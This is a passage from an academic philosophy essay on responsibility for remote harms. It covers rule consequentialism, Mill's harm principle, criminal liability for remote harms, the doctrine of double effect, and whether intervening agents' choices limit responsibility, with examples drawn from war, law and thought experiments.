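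The reply is that a rule has effects apart from the acts that comply with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule with exception after exception gives people too many chances to convince themselves that an exception applies when stealing would suit them. Others will know this and feel less secure in their property. A long rule is also harder to teach. The entry gives an example in which a simple code A would have expected value n once people accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding code B would have n + 5. If it costs 1 to get code A internalised and 7 to get code B internalised, the results are

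code A: n − 1
code B: n + 5 − 7 = n − 2,

so the simpler code is better, even though people who had fully absorbed code B would do more good.

In the landowner case, this gives Paley the result he wanted without counting the effects of a thousand killings against one. If a society taught people not to kill except when the victim was a tyrant with a better heir, more people would kill someone they had misjudged, and everyone else would have to live with knowing that such killings happen. These would be actual effects of teaching the rule. The reply succeeds against the objection that the two theories always agree, because a short, teachable rule will sometimes forbid the act that does the most good.

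That success leads to another objection, which is that a theory built on good consequences should not forbid the act that has the best ones. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, cites Smart's example of a promise to a man dying on a desert island. If nobody else knows of the promise and the hospital needs the money, why should a consequentialist care that a rule forbids breaking it? Hooker answers that rule consequentialism contains no overriding aim of doing the most good. It holds only that we choose rules by their consequences and that the rules determine which acts are wrong. He argues for it on the ground that it justifies moral rules we already find convincing, and does so impartially and better than its rivals.

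Iain Law (1999) accepts that this strategy escapes the original dilemma, but he thinks it leaves too little reason to accept the theory. He also rejects the defence that using rule consequentialism has better results than using act consequentialism, because better results are a reason to adopt a method of choosing, not to accept a standard of rightness. Law's criticism seems fair against anyone who starts, as Paley did, from the claim that usefulness makes acts right. It is weaker against Hooker, whose case depends on how well the theory fits our other moral beliefs. Someone who believes that a harmless secret theft is wrong, for example, has some reason to accept the theory.

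Rule consequentialism also counts some effects of the single act. Hooker includes an overriding rule that one must prevent disasters, up to a limit of self-sacrifice, even when this means breaking a promise or lying. This rule would not apply to a landowner who cheats his tenants, but it might apply to one who was about to massacre them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that rule consequentialists may need to be clearer about how much must be at stake before this rule overrides the one against harming innocent people. Until they are, the theory does not settle some of the cases in which people most want an answer.

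A further problem arises when other people ignore the rule. Suppose the best code requires everyone to restrict their behaviour to protect the environment, but nobody else does. According to Hooker, David Lyons objected in 1965 that it would be unfair to require one person to make a sacrifice that does no good, and Douglas Portmore has argued that this person has no sufficient reason to make it. Derek Parfit replied that the best rules would include one against making sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". Read literally, that exception would also excuse Ewing's taxpayer, whose money makes no appreciable difference because everyone else has paid. A rule consequentialist who wants to condemn him has to limit the exception to cases where too few others are doing their part.

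Parfit had a special reason to care about such cases, because he thought rule consequentialism could explain why it is wrong to harm a great many people imperceptibly. The explanation appeals to the "combined effects" of what we and others do together. Kagan's factories and Paley's thousand coiners raise the same problem. Kagan looked for a chance that the single act would make a difference, while Parfit was willing to condemn the act even if it made no difference.

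### Mill on harm by example

Paley's test would condemn a good deal of private conduct, since almost any vice would do harm if everyone practised it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill denied that society may act on such reasoning. He held that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and must leave alone conduct that affects only the person himself, by which he meant "directly, and in the first instance". He added this qualification because whatever affects a man may affect others through him.

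Mill accepted that a drunkard can harm others by distressing his relatives, becoming a burden and setting a bad example. If drinking leaves him unable to pay his debts or bring up his children, society may punish him for failing his creditors or his family, but not for the drinking. He would be just as guilty if he had put their money into a prudent investment. Similarly, society should not punish a man simply for being drunk, but a soldier or policeman who is drunk on duty deserves punishment. Where someone breaks no definite duty and hurts no identifiable person except himself, Mill thought that society can bear the remaining harm for the sake of freedom.

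Mill answered the worry about bad example separately, arguing that if the conduct is as ruinous as its critics believe, other people will see the ruin too, and on the whole the example should put them off. This is plausible for a drunkard whose neighbours watch his decline, but less so where the damage comes late, as with smoking, because the young see people smoking long before they see anyone ill from it.

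Mill drew his line to settle when society may interfere, which is a different question from whether an act is right. He thought society should leave alone many acts that directly harm others. For example, a person who wins a post in an overcrowded profession gains from the losers' disappointment, but society gives the losers no right to be protected from it. One of his main reasons for the line was that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it is likely to interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. This reason to distrust the public applies even when the conduct is bad.

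In *Utilitarianism*, Mill ties wrongness to deserving punishment and counts the reproaches of one's own conscience as punishment. In *On Liberty*, he also denies that faults which harm only oneself are, strictly speaking, immoral. But conscience can reproach a person for something that neither the law nor his neighbours should punish. So Mill's limit on what society may punish does not support the view that an act is permissible whenever its direct effects on others are harmless.

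As Mill used "directly," someone else's choice can also come between the act and the harm. He thought a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker may deserve punishment for delivering it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. In both cases other people would commit any violence, but it would be more likely and more immediate in the second.

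### Remote harms in the criminal law

Legal theorists have since argued about how far the state may punish conduct for what it may lead others to do. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, by Dennis Baker, defines a remote harm as conduct that would be harmless if it did not encourage some independent person to commit a harmful crime. Baker's main example comes from the "broken windows" theory, which holds that minor disorder leads to serious crime. On this theory, a man who sits quietly begging signals to criminals that nobody is policing the area, and the state punishes him to deter them.

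Joel Feinberg, whose four-volume work on the limits of the criminal law began with *Harm to Others* (1984), judged risky conduct by weighing the gravity and probability of the harm against the conduct's value. He thought the state might prohibit fictional violence that someone could imitate if the author intended the imitation, or contributed to it recklessly or negligently. Andreas von Hirsch argued in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) that this weighing was not enough, because the state must also show that it can fairly impute the eventual harm to the person it punishes. He and A. P. Simester later proposed principles of imputation that would restrict liability for remote harms. A large and probable harm is a reason to act, but it does not by itself explain why the beggar should be punished.

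Duff and Marshall (2014), in *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles*, trace some of the confusion to the phrase "the harm principle", which covers two ideas. The first is that we have good reason to criminalise conduct if it wrongfully causes harm to others or risks causing it. The second, which Duff and Marshall (2015) offer as a rough approximation, is that we have good reason to criminalise conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm to others. Mill's wording, "to prevent harm to others", fits either. The beggar's conduct may fail the first test but pass the second, if clearing the streets of beggars really does reduce crime. Paley's account of guilt belongs with the second idea, because he measured guilt by the mischief that would follow if the law tolerated acts of that sort.

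Bernard Harcourt argued in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999) that the harm principle no longer served the purpose Mill designed it for. Campaigners against begging, pornography and drug use had once appealed to morality, but by the 1990s they appealed to harm, and they could nearly always find some. The broken-windows argument, for example, treats a nuisance as a harm by counting the crimes that other people may commit later. Once both sides in a dispute can point to harms, the principle cannot settle it, because it gives no way of comparing them.

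Baker answers by asking how the person is connected to the crime. According to *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms* (2007), people become "normatively involved" in someone else's crime when they knowingly assist it, intentionally encourage it or underwrite it. A man who begs quietly does none of these things. Baker would let the state set this requirement aside only when necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm, and he thinks the crime supposed to follow from broken windows is not grave enough.

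## The view that intended effects count differently from side effects

Baker's test for remote harms depends partly on intention, since someone who means to encourage a crime is involved in it and a man who begs quietly is not. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect, according to which a harm may be permissible as a side effect even if it would be wrong as a means, think intention matters to harms of every kind, including those people cause directly.

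Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to the thirteenth century, when Thomas Aquinas asked *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* Augustine had thought it unlawful for a private person. Aquinas answered that an act can have two effects of which the person intends only one, and that the act takes its moral character from the intended one. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is a side effect. Aquinas added that such an act becomes unlawful if it is "out of proportion to the end", so a man who uses more violence than he needs does wrong even if he means only to defend himself.

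Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas's account of killing in self-defense is the modern doctrine of double effect. In *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, Joseph Mangan (1949) discusses Vicente Alonso's view that Aquinas used "intend" only of a person's ultimate end. If Alonso is right, Aquinas allowed the defender to kill as a means, which the doctrine forbids. Mangan replies that Aquinas let public officials intend a man's death only for the sake of the common good. An official who does this intends the death as a means, so Aquinas must have thought that people intend means as well as ends.

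In Mangan's version, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if it meets four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The third condition has to concern the person's plan, not the actual course of events. Roughley (2007), in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, imagines a pilot who bombs a munitions depot, knowing that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders because of the children's deaths, not the loss of the depot. If the condition concerned actual causes, the raid would be wrong because it ended the war, but might have been permissible had it achieved nothing.

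### The two bombers

The standard example compares two pilots. The strategic bomber (called the tactical bomber by some writers) attacks a military target and foresees that the blast will kill civilians nearby. The terror bomber attacks civilians so that their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Suppose the raids kill the same number of people and do equal good. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly because he uses the deaths as a means, while the strategic bomber may be acting permissibly.

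McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains why many people want to distinguish intended effects from side effects. Almost any modern war kills innocent civilians, so if intended and unintended killing were morally alike, we would seem to have to choose between pacifism and condoning terrorism.

The effects are equally close in both raids. Civilians die within moments of the explosion, and no one else's choice comes between the bomb and the deaths. The deaths are direct in one raid and indirect in the other only in the sense based on intention.

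The strategic bomber still has to meet the fourth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she doesn't intend the patient's death. It also reports Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must try to minimise it, even at some extra risk to themselves. A pilot who could spare the houses by flying lower might have to do so.

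The doctrine therefore ranks effects without excluding any. On a secular version, an intended harm simply needs a stronger justification than a side effect does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a raid must save at least twice as many lives as it takes if the deaths are a side effect, and twenty times as many if they are a means. If each raid kills 100 civilians, then

the strategic bomber must save 2 × 100 = 200 lives
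the terror bomber must save 20 × 100 = 2,000 lives.

If wreckage from the factory will also poison a river and kill 50 more people over the next ten years, the strategic bomber must save 300 people (2 × 150). On the traditional Catholic version, no number of lives saved could justify the terror bombing, but the strategic bomber must still weigh the deaths downstream. Peter Cataldo, whom the encyclopedia cites, reports that Catholic moralists also consider how near and how certain a side effect is. Remote deaths may therefore carry less weight, but the bomber must still consider them.

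Roughley explains why we can't disown the side effects of our actions. Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a dreadful hangover. She doesn't aim at the hangover, but she does more than predict it, because she accepts it as part of what she has chosen.

### Why Finnis, Grisez and Boyle avoid the word "direct"

Some statements of the doctrine put the third condition in terms of causal order. Henry Davis, in a Catholic textbook, required the good effect to follow from the act at least as "immediately and directly" as the bad one. Finnis and colleagues think this was a mistake, because it replaces what the person chose with what an onlooker would see. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades. The destruction of his body comes before their survival and causes it, but he chose to use his body as a shield, and his death was not part of that plan.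 His death is direct in the causal sense, but on their account he does not intend it. They use the terms "intended" and "side effect" to keep causal order separate from what the person chose.

Shelly Kagan objects that if another man had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that the shover intended the harm as a means, so we should say the same of the soldier who throws himself on it. Finnis and his co-authors could reply that the shover also intends only to shield others from the blast, and that his act is wrong because it is unjust to the soldier. This reply is consistent, but the rule against intended killing would then not cover what looks like a clear case of it.

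Finnis and his co-authors accept a similar result in a much harder case. Surgeons once faced births in which the baby's head was too large to pass, and both mother and baby would die if nothing was done. They could save the mother by crushing the baby's skull. Many Catholic moralists regard this operation as direct killing. Finnis and his co-authors argue that the surgeon need not intend the death, because his aim is to make the head smaller and he would do the same if the baby had already died. They do not conclude from this that the operation is permissible, since the surgeon must still ask whether it is fair to the baby.

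An act can thus be gravely wrong because of a death that is only a side effect. In one of their examples, a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb weeks before she needs the operation, although waiting would have saved the baby at little extra risk to her. In another, a man blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths contribute nothing to his plan, but he is willing to cause them. A hospital doctor who lets a patient die while he goes out to complete a profitable deal may even be guiltier than a shopkeeper who deliberately kills a mobster extorting money from her.

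### Civilians who only need to look dead

If the surgeon intends only a smaller head, the terror bomber can make a similar claim. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until the enemy surrenders. If they had all hidden in deep shelters without the enemy knowing, his plan would have worked just as well. Strictly speaking, their deaths are not his means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the deaths seem too close to what he intends for him to deny intending them.

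In an example Philippa Foot discussed, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while flood water rises behind him. The explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They might say they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a gunman hired to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal.

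The obvious repair is to say that people intend whatever is very close to what they aim at. Foot saw that this leaves open where to draw the line, and McMahan shows that it also causes trouble in cases of self-defense. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends to disable him and not to kill him. But in her case, disabling and killing are at least as closely connected as looking dead and being dead are in the bomber's case. So any test of closeness that counts the bomber as intending to kill seems likely to count her as intending to kill too.

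In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) proposes a version of the view that doesn't depend on how close the harm is to what the agent intends. He distinguishes two ways of causing harm. In direct harmful agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In indirect harmful agency, either he doesn't intend to involve them in this way or the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to the harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct even if he doesn't intend anyone's death, because he intends his bombs to hit people. The strategic bomber's agency is indirect because he has no use for the civilians and would gladly bomb the factory without them. Quinn thought that direct agency needs a stronger justification because it treats people as if they were available for the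 agent's purposes.

"Direct" here has a sixth meaning, close to the intention-based sense but broader. What the agent intends for the victim may be harmless in itself and may lead to harm through a long chain of causes. The soldier who throws himself on the grenade counts as acting directly in this sense, because he deliberately uses himself to save his comrades. If his act is permissible, that cannot be because his agency was indirect, though his consent might explain it.

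McMahan tests Quinn's version with a man who asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does, killing him. The nephew involved his uncle for a purpose and harm resulted, but the nephew did nothing wrong. Someone who summons a citizen for jury duty also deliberately involves him in something that restricts his liberty. Quinn kept his principle from counting against such acts by applying it only to acts that would infringe a right whatever the agent intended. Asking for help with the windows infringes no right, and neither, normally, does a jury summons.

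McMahan then changes the nephew's motive. The nephew now wants to inherit and sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike him. The request is the same, so it infringes no more rights than before, and Quinn's principle no longer gives a reason to object to it.

McMahan's own repair asks what the agent believes about the effect he intends. His principle covers anyone who means to involve a person in his plans and intends an effect on that person which is

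- bad for the person in itself;
- harmful under some other description that the agent knows of; or
- enough, the agent believes, to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one.

The terror bomber believes that bombs landing on people will kill them, so the principle rules out his act even if he says he needs them only to appear dead. It permits what the innocent nephew does, because he foresees only a tiny risk, but not what the scheming nephew does, because he wants his uncle to face that risk. The jury summons would count as harmful direct agency, but McMahan thinks that the citizen's duty to serve cancels the objection. Consent or guilt can also cancel it, which is how he justifies the woman with the flame-thrower.

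This repair seems to me to handle the cases best of the three, because the bomber can't escape it by describing his aim more narrowly. But it leaves more for the cancelling factors to explain. McMahan admits it is puzzling why anyone may kill a morally innocent attacker. His principle would also count crushing the baby's skull as direct agency, and the baby has neither consented nor done wrong.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, doubt that Quinn's distinction makes a moral difference. In their example, a bomb in a box is beside some valuable books in a library. In one version, we ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry the box away, and the bomb kills her. In another, we carry it to the far side of the room, leave it on the table where she is working and run. Mary is useful to us only in the first version, so Quinn's principle makes it harder to justify,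 but they think both are equally hard to justify.

But books are a poor test, because killing Mary to save them is grossly disproportionate either way. The example therefore cannot reveal a difference in how much good would justify each act. Suppose instead that the bomb would otherwise kill five people. Moving it towards Mary then resembles turning a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one, which many people accept. Tricking her into carrying it seems worse to many of the same people. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* defends a version of Quinn's principle limited to cases where the good cannot come about without some harm, the agent foresees that harm, and no less serious harm would suffice. But *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the closeness objection remains unanswered.

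### Whether intention bears on permissibility

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the doctrine is wrong to make an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intentions. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She argued that it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions. In her view, he needs to consider the factory, the hospital and the war.

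T. M. Scanlon developed a similar objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that whether an act is permissible depends on the considerations for and against it, while the agent's reasons for acting bear on how well he decided. On this account, the terror raid is wrong because there is no military target whose destruction could justify the deaths. If a pilot bombs a legitimate target, with proportionate casualties, because he hates the people living nearby, he acts permissibly but shows a terrible character.

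McMahan replies with a case of two nephews who make the same request, with the same risk to their uncle. If only one of them acts wrongly, his intention must make the difference. Scanlon could answer that both requests are permissible, though one nephew is wicked. I find it hard to call this answer mistaken, because a bystander who knew the odds would have no more reason to intervene in one case than in the other.

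A better reply is that people decide on plans as well as single acts, and a plan settles what they will do if things change. If the civilians leave before the raid, the strategic bomber still bombs the factory, but the terror bomber looks for people elsewhere. McMahan makes a related point about a passer-by who could give an accident victim first aid at some risk to herself. She is permitted to decline because of the risk. It seems worse if she declines so that he will die and her friends can have his organs. We can call this wrong without saying that she must help him, since she could instead leave him because of the risk.

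Scanlon could accept that plans matter as evidence of what a person will do next, and still deny that they matter in themselves. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with him that intention in itself never makes an act permissible or wrong. But he rejects several popular arguments for this view, including the claims that we can't choose our intentions and that it is odd to consult them when deciding. He thinks the best evidence for the view is that attempts to show that intention does matter have failed. If he is right, the strategic and terror bombers differ only in the facts of their raids, and every foreseen death must be weighed in the same way.

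### The chairman and the environment

The doctrine also requires that people can tell what someone intends before they decide whether he did wrong. An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), casts doubt on this. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one story the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help it. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead, with the predicted results.

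Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally. The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories, and only whether the side effect was good or bad differed. A second experiment, about an officer whose order would move soldiers into or out of danger, produced a similar split.

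The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this matters for double effect. If people call a harm intended because they already disapprove of it, the intention can't be their independent reason for disapproving. If someone turned a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower, we might want to say that he intended the man's death, though we would call it a side effect if he had been saving five people. In both cases, the workman contributes nothing to the rescue.

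The experiment is weaker evidence against a careful version of the doctrine. Knobe asked whether the chairman acted "intentionally", which is a broader question than whether the harm was his end or his means. Finnis and his co-authors accept that people may call a foreseen and accepted death intentional in some ordinary senses, and the environmental harm in Knobe's story would be a side effect by their test. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Richard Holton's suggestion that people may violate a norm intentionally just by knowing that they are violating it, but comply with one intentionally only if they intend to comply. That would explain the uneven answers without supposing that disapproval distorts them. The result is still a reason for caution about cases like the surgeon's, where "he obviously meant to kill the baby" may express a moral judgement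 more than an observation about his plan.

### Answering for what follows from a wrong act

Two philosophers went further and tied a person's responsibility for later effects to whether the original act was wrong. Immanuel Kant did so in a 1797 essay on lying, in which a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. You say no, but your friend has slipped out without your knowing, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thought you could justly be held responsible for the death because you lied. If you had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. But if you tell the truth and the murderer finds your friend, Kant says, the law cannot hold you responsible.

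In his discussion of accidental killing, Aquinas held that a man who takes due care in a lawful occupation isn't guilty if someone dies as a result, but a man doing something unlawful is. Kant was stricter, holding the liar liable even for consequences he could not have foreseen.

Kant thought the lie was wrong because everyone owes the truth to everyone, so no effect, direct or indirect, could make it permissible. Yet he held the liar liable for a death that the liar neither intended nor foresaw, and that another man freely chose to cause. His rule also makes liability depend on luck, since the liar would not be liable for the same lie if the friend stayed hidden.

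Elizabeth Anscombe's rule grew out of a dispute about war. She opposed Oxford's 1956 decision to give President Truman an honorary degree, because he had authorised the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)*). Two years later, in "Modern Moral Philosophy", she attacked what she called consequentialism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998) defines her use of the term as the view that a person's intention is irrelevant to whether he is responsible for something. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

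She proposed instead that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad acts but get no credit for the good ones, and that they are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good acts. Her example is a man with a child to support who must either do something disgraceful or go to prison. If he goes to prison, the child loses his support, but he has not done the same thing as a man who simply abandons his child. If he does the disgraceful thing, he can't excuse it by pointing to the child.

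This rule makes a wrongdoer answerable for remote harms as well as near ones. It comes closer to excluding effects when the act is good, because the agent then seems to have nothing to answer for. But foreseen side effects help to settle whether the act is good. Anscombe made this clearer in a 1982 paper on double effect, where she held that some, but not all, unintended deaths are murder. A pilot therefore can't call his raid on a factory good and ignore the houses around it, because whether the raid was good depends partly on who he expected to be in them.

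## The view that other people's choices limit what we answer for

Kant held the liar responsible for a death that the murderer freely chose to cause. Most lawyers would hold only the murderer responsible, and many philosophers agree. In their view, someone who freely decides to do harm is responsible for it, and whoever made it possible bears less responsibility or none. Philosophers call the person who makes the later choice an intervening agent.

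The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the view its best-known defence in *Causation in the Law*. They started from how people talk about causes. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, retells their example of a fire. No fire burns without oxygen, but people usually say that a short circuit, a lightning strike or a dropped cigarette caused it. Hart and Honoré thought that people choose among the many necessary conditions by looking for something abnormal or for a free and deliberate human act. What counts as abnormal depends on the setting, so oxygen could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that takes care to keep it out. In their view, a free act that exploits a situation breaks the causal connection between the harm and whatever created the situation, even if anyone could have predicted the act. If a builder leaves a ladder against a wall in a street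 full of burglars and one of them climbs it to steal, the burglar, not the builder, causes the theft by this principle.

Criminal courts in Britain and America apply a version of this principle, which Bazargan-Forward quotes in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016). A second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it and the two are not acting together. The principle is more disputed in civil cases. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) criticise the drafters of an American restatement of tort law for denying that negligence law has special rules for remote actors. They think the drafters presented a recommended change as a description of existing law.

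Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of ordinary language. Summers compared their two principles with later psychological experiments on how people pick one cause out of several, and concluded that the evidence supports both. If so, judges who appeal to "common sense" about causes may be describing how people actually think about them, although the legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls the phrase an empty slogan.

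Evidence about how people pick causes doesn't settle how much blame the first person deserves, let alone whether he acted permissibly. People's disapproval may affect whom they call the cause, as it seemed to affect what they called intentional in Knobe's experiment. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay that brings experimental methods to law, describes American legal realists who held a similar view of judges. They thought that calling someone the proximate cause of a harm only means that he is legally responsible for it, and that judges use the phrase to disguise a moral judgement. The essay treats this position as extreme.

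Hart and Honoré's principle also differs from a principle about permissibility because a court asks after the event whom to hold liable, while someone deciding what to do asks what will happen if he does it. The court may have good reason to pick out one person. Suppose a man borrows a drill from his neighbour's house and leaves the door unlocked, knowing that an arsonist is waiting outside. The arsonist causes the fire by Hart and Honoré's principle, but the man should still have locked the door.

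### Why a later choice might matter

People who share the intuition have found it hard to explain. Bazargan-Forward quotes the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, who called its source "a bit mysterious", and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who called it an intuition in search of a foundation.

Probability explains part of it. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a ride and damages property. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 20% chance of a vandal taking the bulldozer and a 50% chance of his then doing damage. The worker ran a risk of

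0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

or 10%, while the vandal ran a risk of 50%. But an earlier act can also be the riskier one. Suppose that an act has a 95% chance of leading a reckless person to do something that is 95% likely to cause harm. It has a 5% chance of leading a careful person to do the same thing instead, with only a 5% chance of harm. The risk of the first act is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

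If the careful person happens to be the one who acts, he runs a 5% risk, and the person who acted before him ran a risk of about 90%.

The worker is just as careless in another version of the bulldozer case, where he forgets to lock the parking brake on a night of gales and the wind does the damage. Bazargan-Forward thinks the difference is that the vandal, unlike the wind, wrongs the worker as well as the owner, because he uses the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and makes the worker liable to pay for the result. This explains why the vandal acts worse than the worker, but it doesn't make the worker's carelessness any less serious.

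Abrams (2023) argues in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* that courts should trace responsibility backwards from the injury and stop when they reach causes near enough to bear all of it. The chain breaks there because no responsibility is left to trace, however near or far the earlier causes were. This makes sense if a court has to decide who pays. But moral responsibility doesn't run out in the same way, since a man who hires a killer can be fully responsible for the death even though the killer is too.

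Philosophers who accept a rule against harming can limit how it applies to harms that come about through other people's choices. Quinn suggested that the rule's special strictness may not cover harms that are "remote from what we do" and that trace more directly to someone else's wrongdoing. Fiona Woollard has considered the idea that bringing about harm through another person's voluntary act might not count as harming. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, quote both remarks because they would block their argument that a strict rule against harming would forbid almost everything we do. They reply that the suggestion mistakes a fact about words for a moral difference. Saying that Charles Manson killed many people may give the false impression that he held the knife, but saying that Stalin killed millions misleads nobody. Philippa Foot thought that having someone killed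 isn't strictly killing him, but that it seems morally just the same.

Stalin and Manson wanted people dead, though, and Quinn's remark is more plausible about someone who only foresees that his act will provoke a stranger. Woollard's own theory leaves this case open. In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, she defends Foot's idea that a person brings about an outcome when his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it, but says philosophers still have to explain what makes something part of a sequence. Their explanation would have to settle whether a sequence can pass through a stranger's decision.

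Self-defence gives the view its best intuitive support. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, imagines that if he fights off an attacker, the attacker will vent his frustration on weaker victims. This is regrettable, but Hurka may still defend himself, and many people would say that the attacker is responsible for the later attacks. Yet a man may also duck to avoid a falling branch that will then hit the person behind him, and nobody makes a later choice in that case. So the permission to fight back may come from the right to protect oneself rather than from the attacker's later choice. Hurka notes that the fear of starting later wars is a more persuasive objection to intervention by outsiders than to self-defence by a country under attack.

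### An invasion that provokes an insurgency

Outside intervention is therefore a better test. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 set off an insurgency whose members killed thousands of Iraqi civilians. Before the 1999 bombing of Serbia, NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, warned that Serb forces would almost certainly attack civilians in response. In an earlier paper, *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, Bazargan-Forward asks how far the intervening side must answer for such killings. They are enabled harms, meaning harms that someone else chooses to do and would not have done without one's act.

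In Bazargan's example, a dictatorship begins to massacre a minority. A superpower can stop it only by invading, overthrowing the government and occupying the country. The invasion itself kills few civilians, but soldiers of the defeated army form an insurgency and murder fellow citizens to deter cooperation with the occupiers. If the superpower leaves early, the old regime will return and resume the massacres. The harm the superpower itself inflicts is small enough for the war to be justified, so whether the war is proportionate depends on how much weight to give the insurgents' killings.

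Bazargan distinguishes three positions, which we can compare using invented figures. Suppose that the war will prevent 20,000 murders, that the invading army will kill 2,000 civilians as a side effect, and that the insurgents will kill 12,000. Suppose also that a war is permissible only if it saves at least two lives for every death that counts against it.

| Enabled harms | Deaths counted | Lives the war must save | Is the war proportionate? |
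|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Counted at half weight | 2,000 + 6,000 = 8,000 | 16,000 | Yes |
| Counted in full | 2,000 + 12,000 = 14,000 | 28,000 | No |

Ignoring the deaths we enable others to cause has extreme results. Bazargan imagines two ways of saving ten innocent people. One requires killing one innocent person, and the other would enable someone else to kill a million. If enabled deaths don't count, the first option counts as one death and the second as none. People who fight for a good cause must choose the less harmful of two effective means, so they would have to choose the option that enables a million deaths.

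McMahan, in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War*, makes the same point with a mugger who will kill bystanders if his victim does the only thing that would save the victim's wallet. If other people's choices remove our responsibility, the victim may ignore the bystanders. The Christian fanatics in Florida who burned a Koran could likewise have ignored the deadly riots they predictably provoked. Hurka's example is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. On this view, if NATO had fought to defend the country knowing that nuclear war would follow, the Soviet Union would have been responsible for all the war's victims, and NATO's decision would not have been wrong.

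A defender could say that NATO would still have had a reason to prevent those deaths, just as a passer-by has a reason to stop a murder he had no part in. This reply avoids the absurd result only by counting the deaths against the act after all.

### Counting them in full, or at a discount

McMahan sees much to be said for discounting enabled harms only for the chance that they won't happen. He imagines two ways of achieving a just aim. One would kill some innocent people at once as a side effect. The other would kill nobody at once but would certainly provoke the enemy into killing a larger number. If the numbers were 100 and 150 (invented figures) and provoked deaths counted half as much, the 150 would count as 75, so we ought to choose the second way even though 50 more people would die. McMahan thinks we should do whatever leads to the fewest killings, which means giving the provoked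 deaths full weight. The example is a problem for any fixed discount, because one could always choose figures that make the deadlier option look better.

On McMahan's view, the way an act leads to a death can matter even when nobody's later choice is involved. Suppose ten enemy fighters are also surgeons, each about to perform an operation on a civilian that nobody else can do. If an army kills the fighters, the ten patients will die. McMahan thinks killing the fighters might be proportionate even where killing ten bystanders would not be, because the army would be preventing the patients' rescue.

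Bazargan objects that counting enabled harms in full would condemn almost every war. He cites David Rodin's suggestion that defeating Nazi Germany may ultimately have caused more harm than it averted. If the Allies had to answer for everything their decision to fight on led Germany to do, their war might have been disproportionate. But the objection depends on a very uncertain estimate of what Germany would have done after winning, and on what counts as a benefit. Hurka argues that the self-determination of millions of people can justify a good deal of force, so a defensive war might be proportionate even if it didn't reduce the number of deaths.

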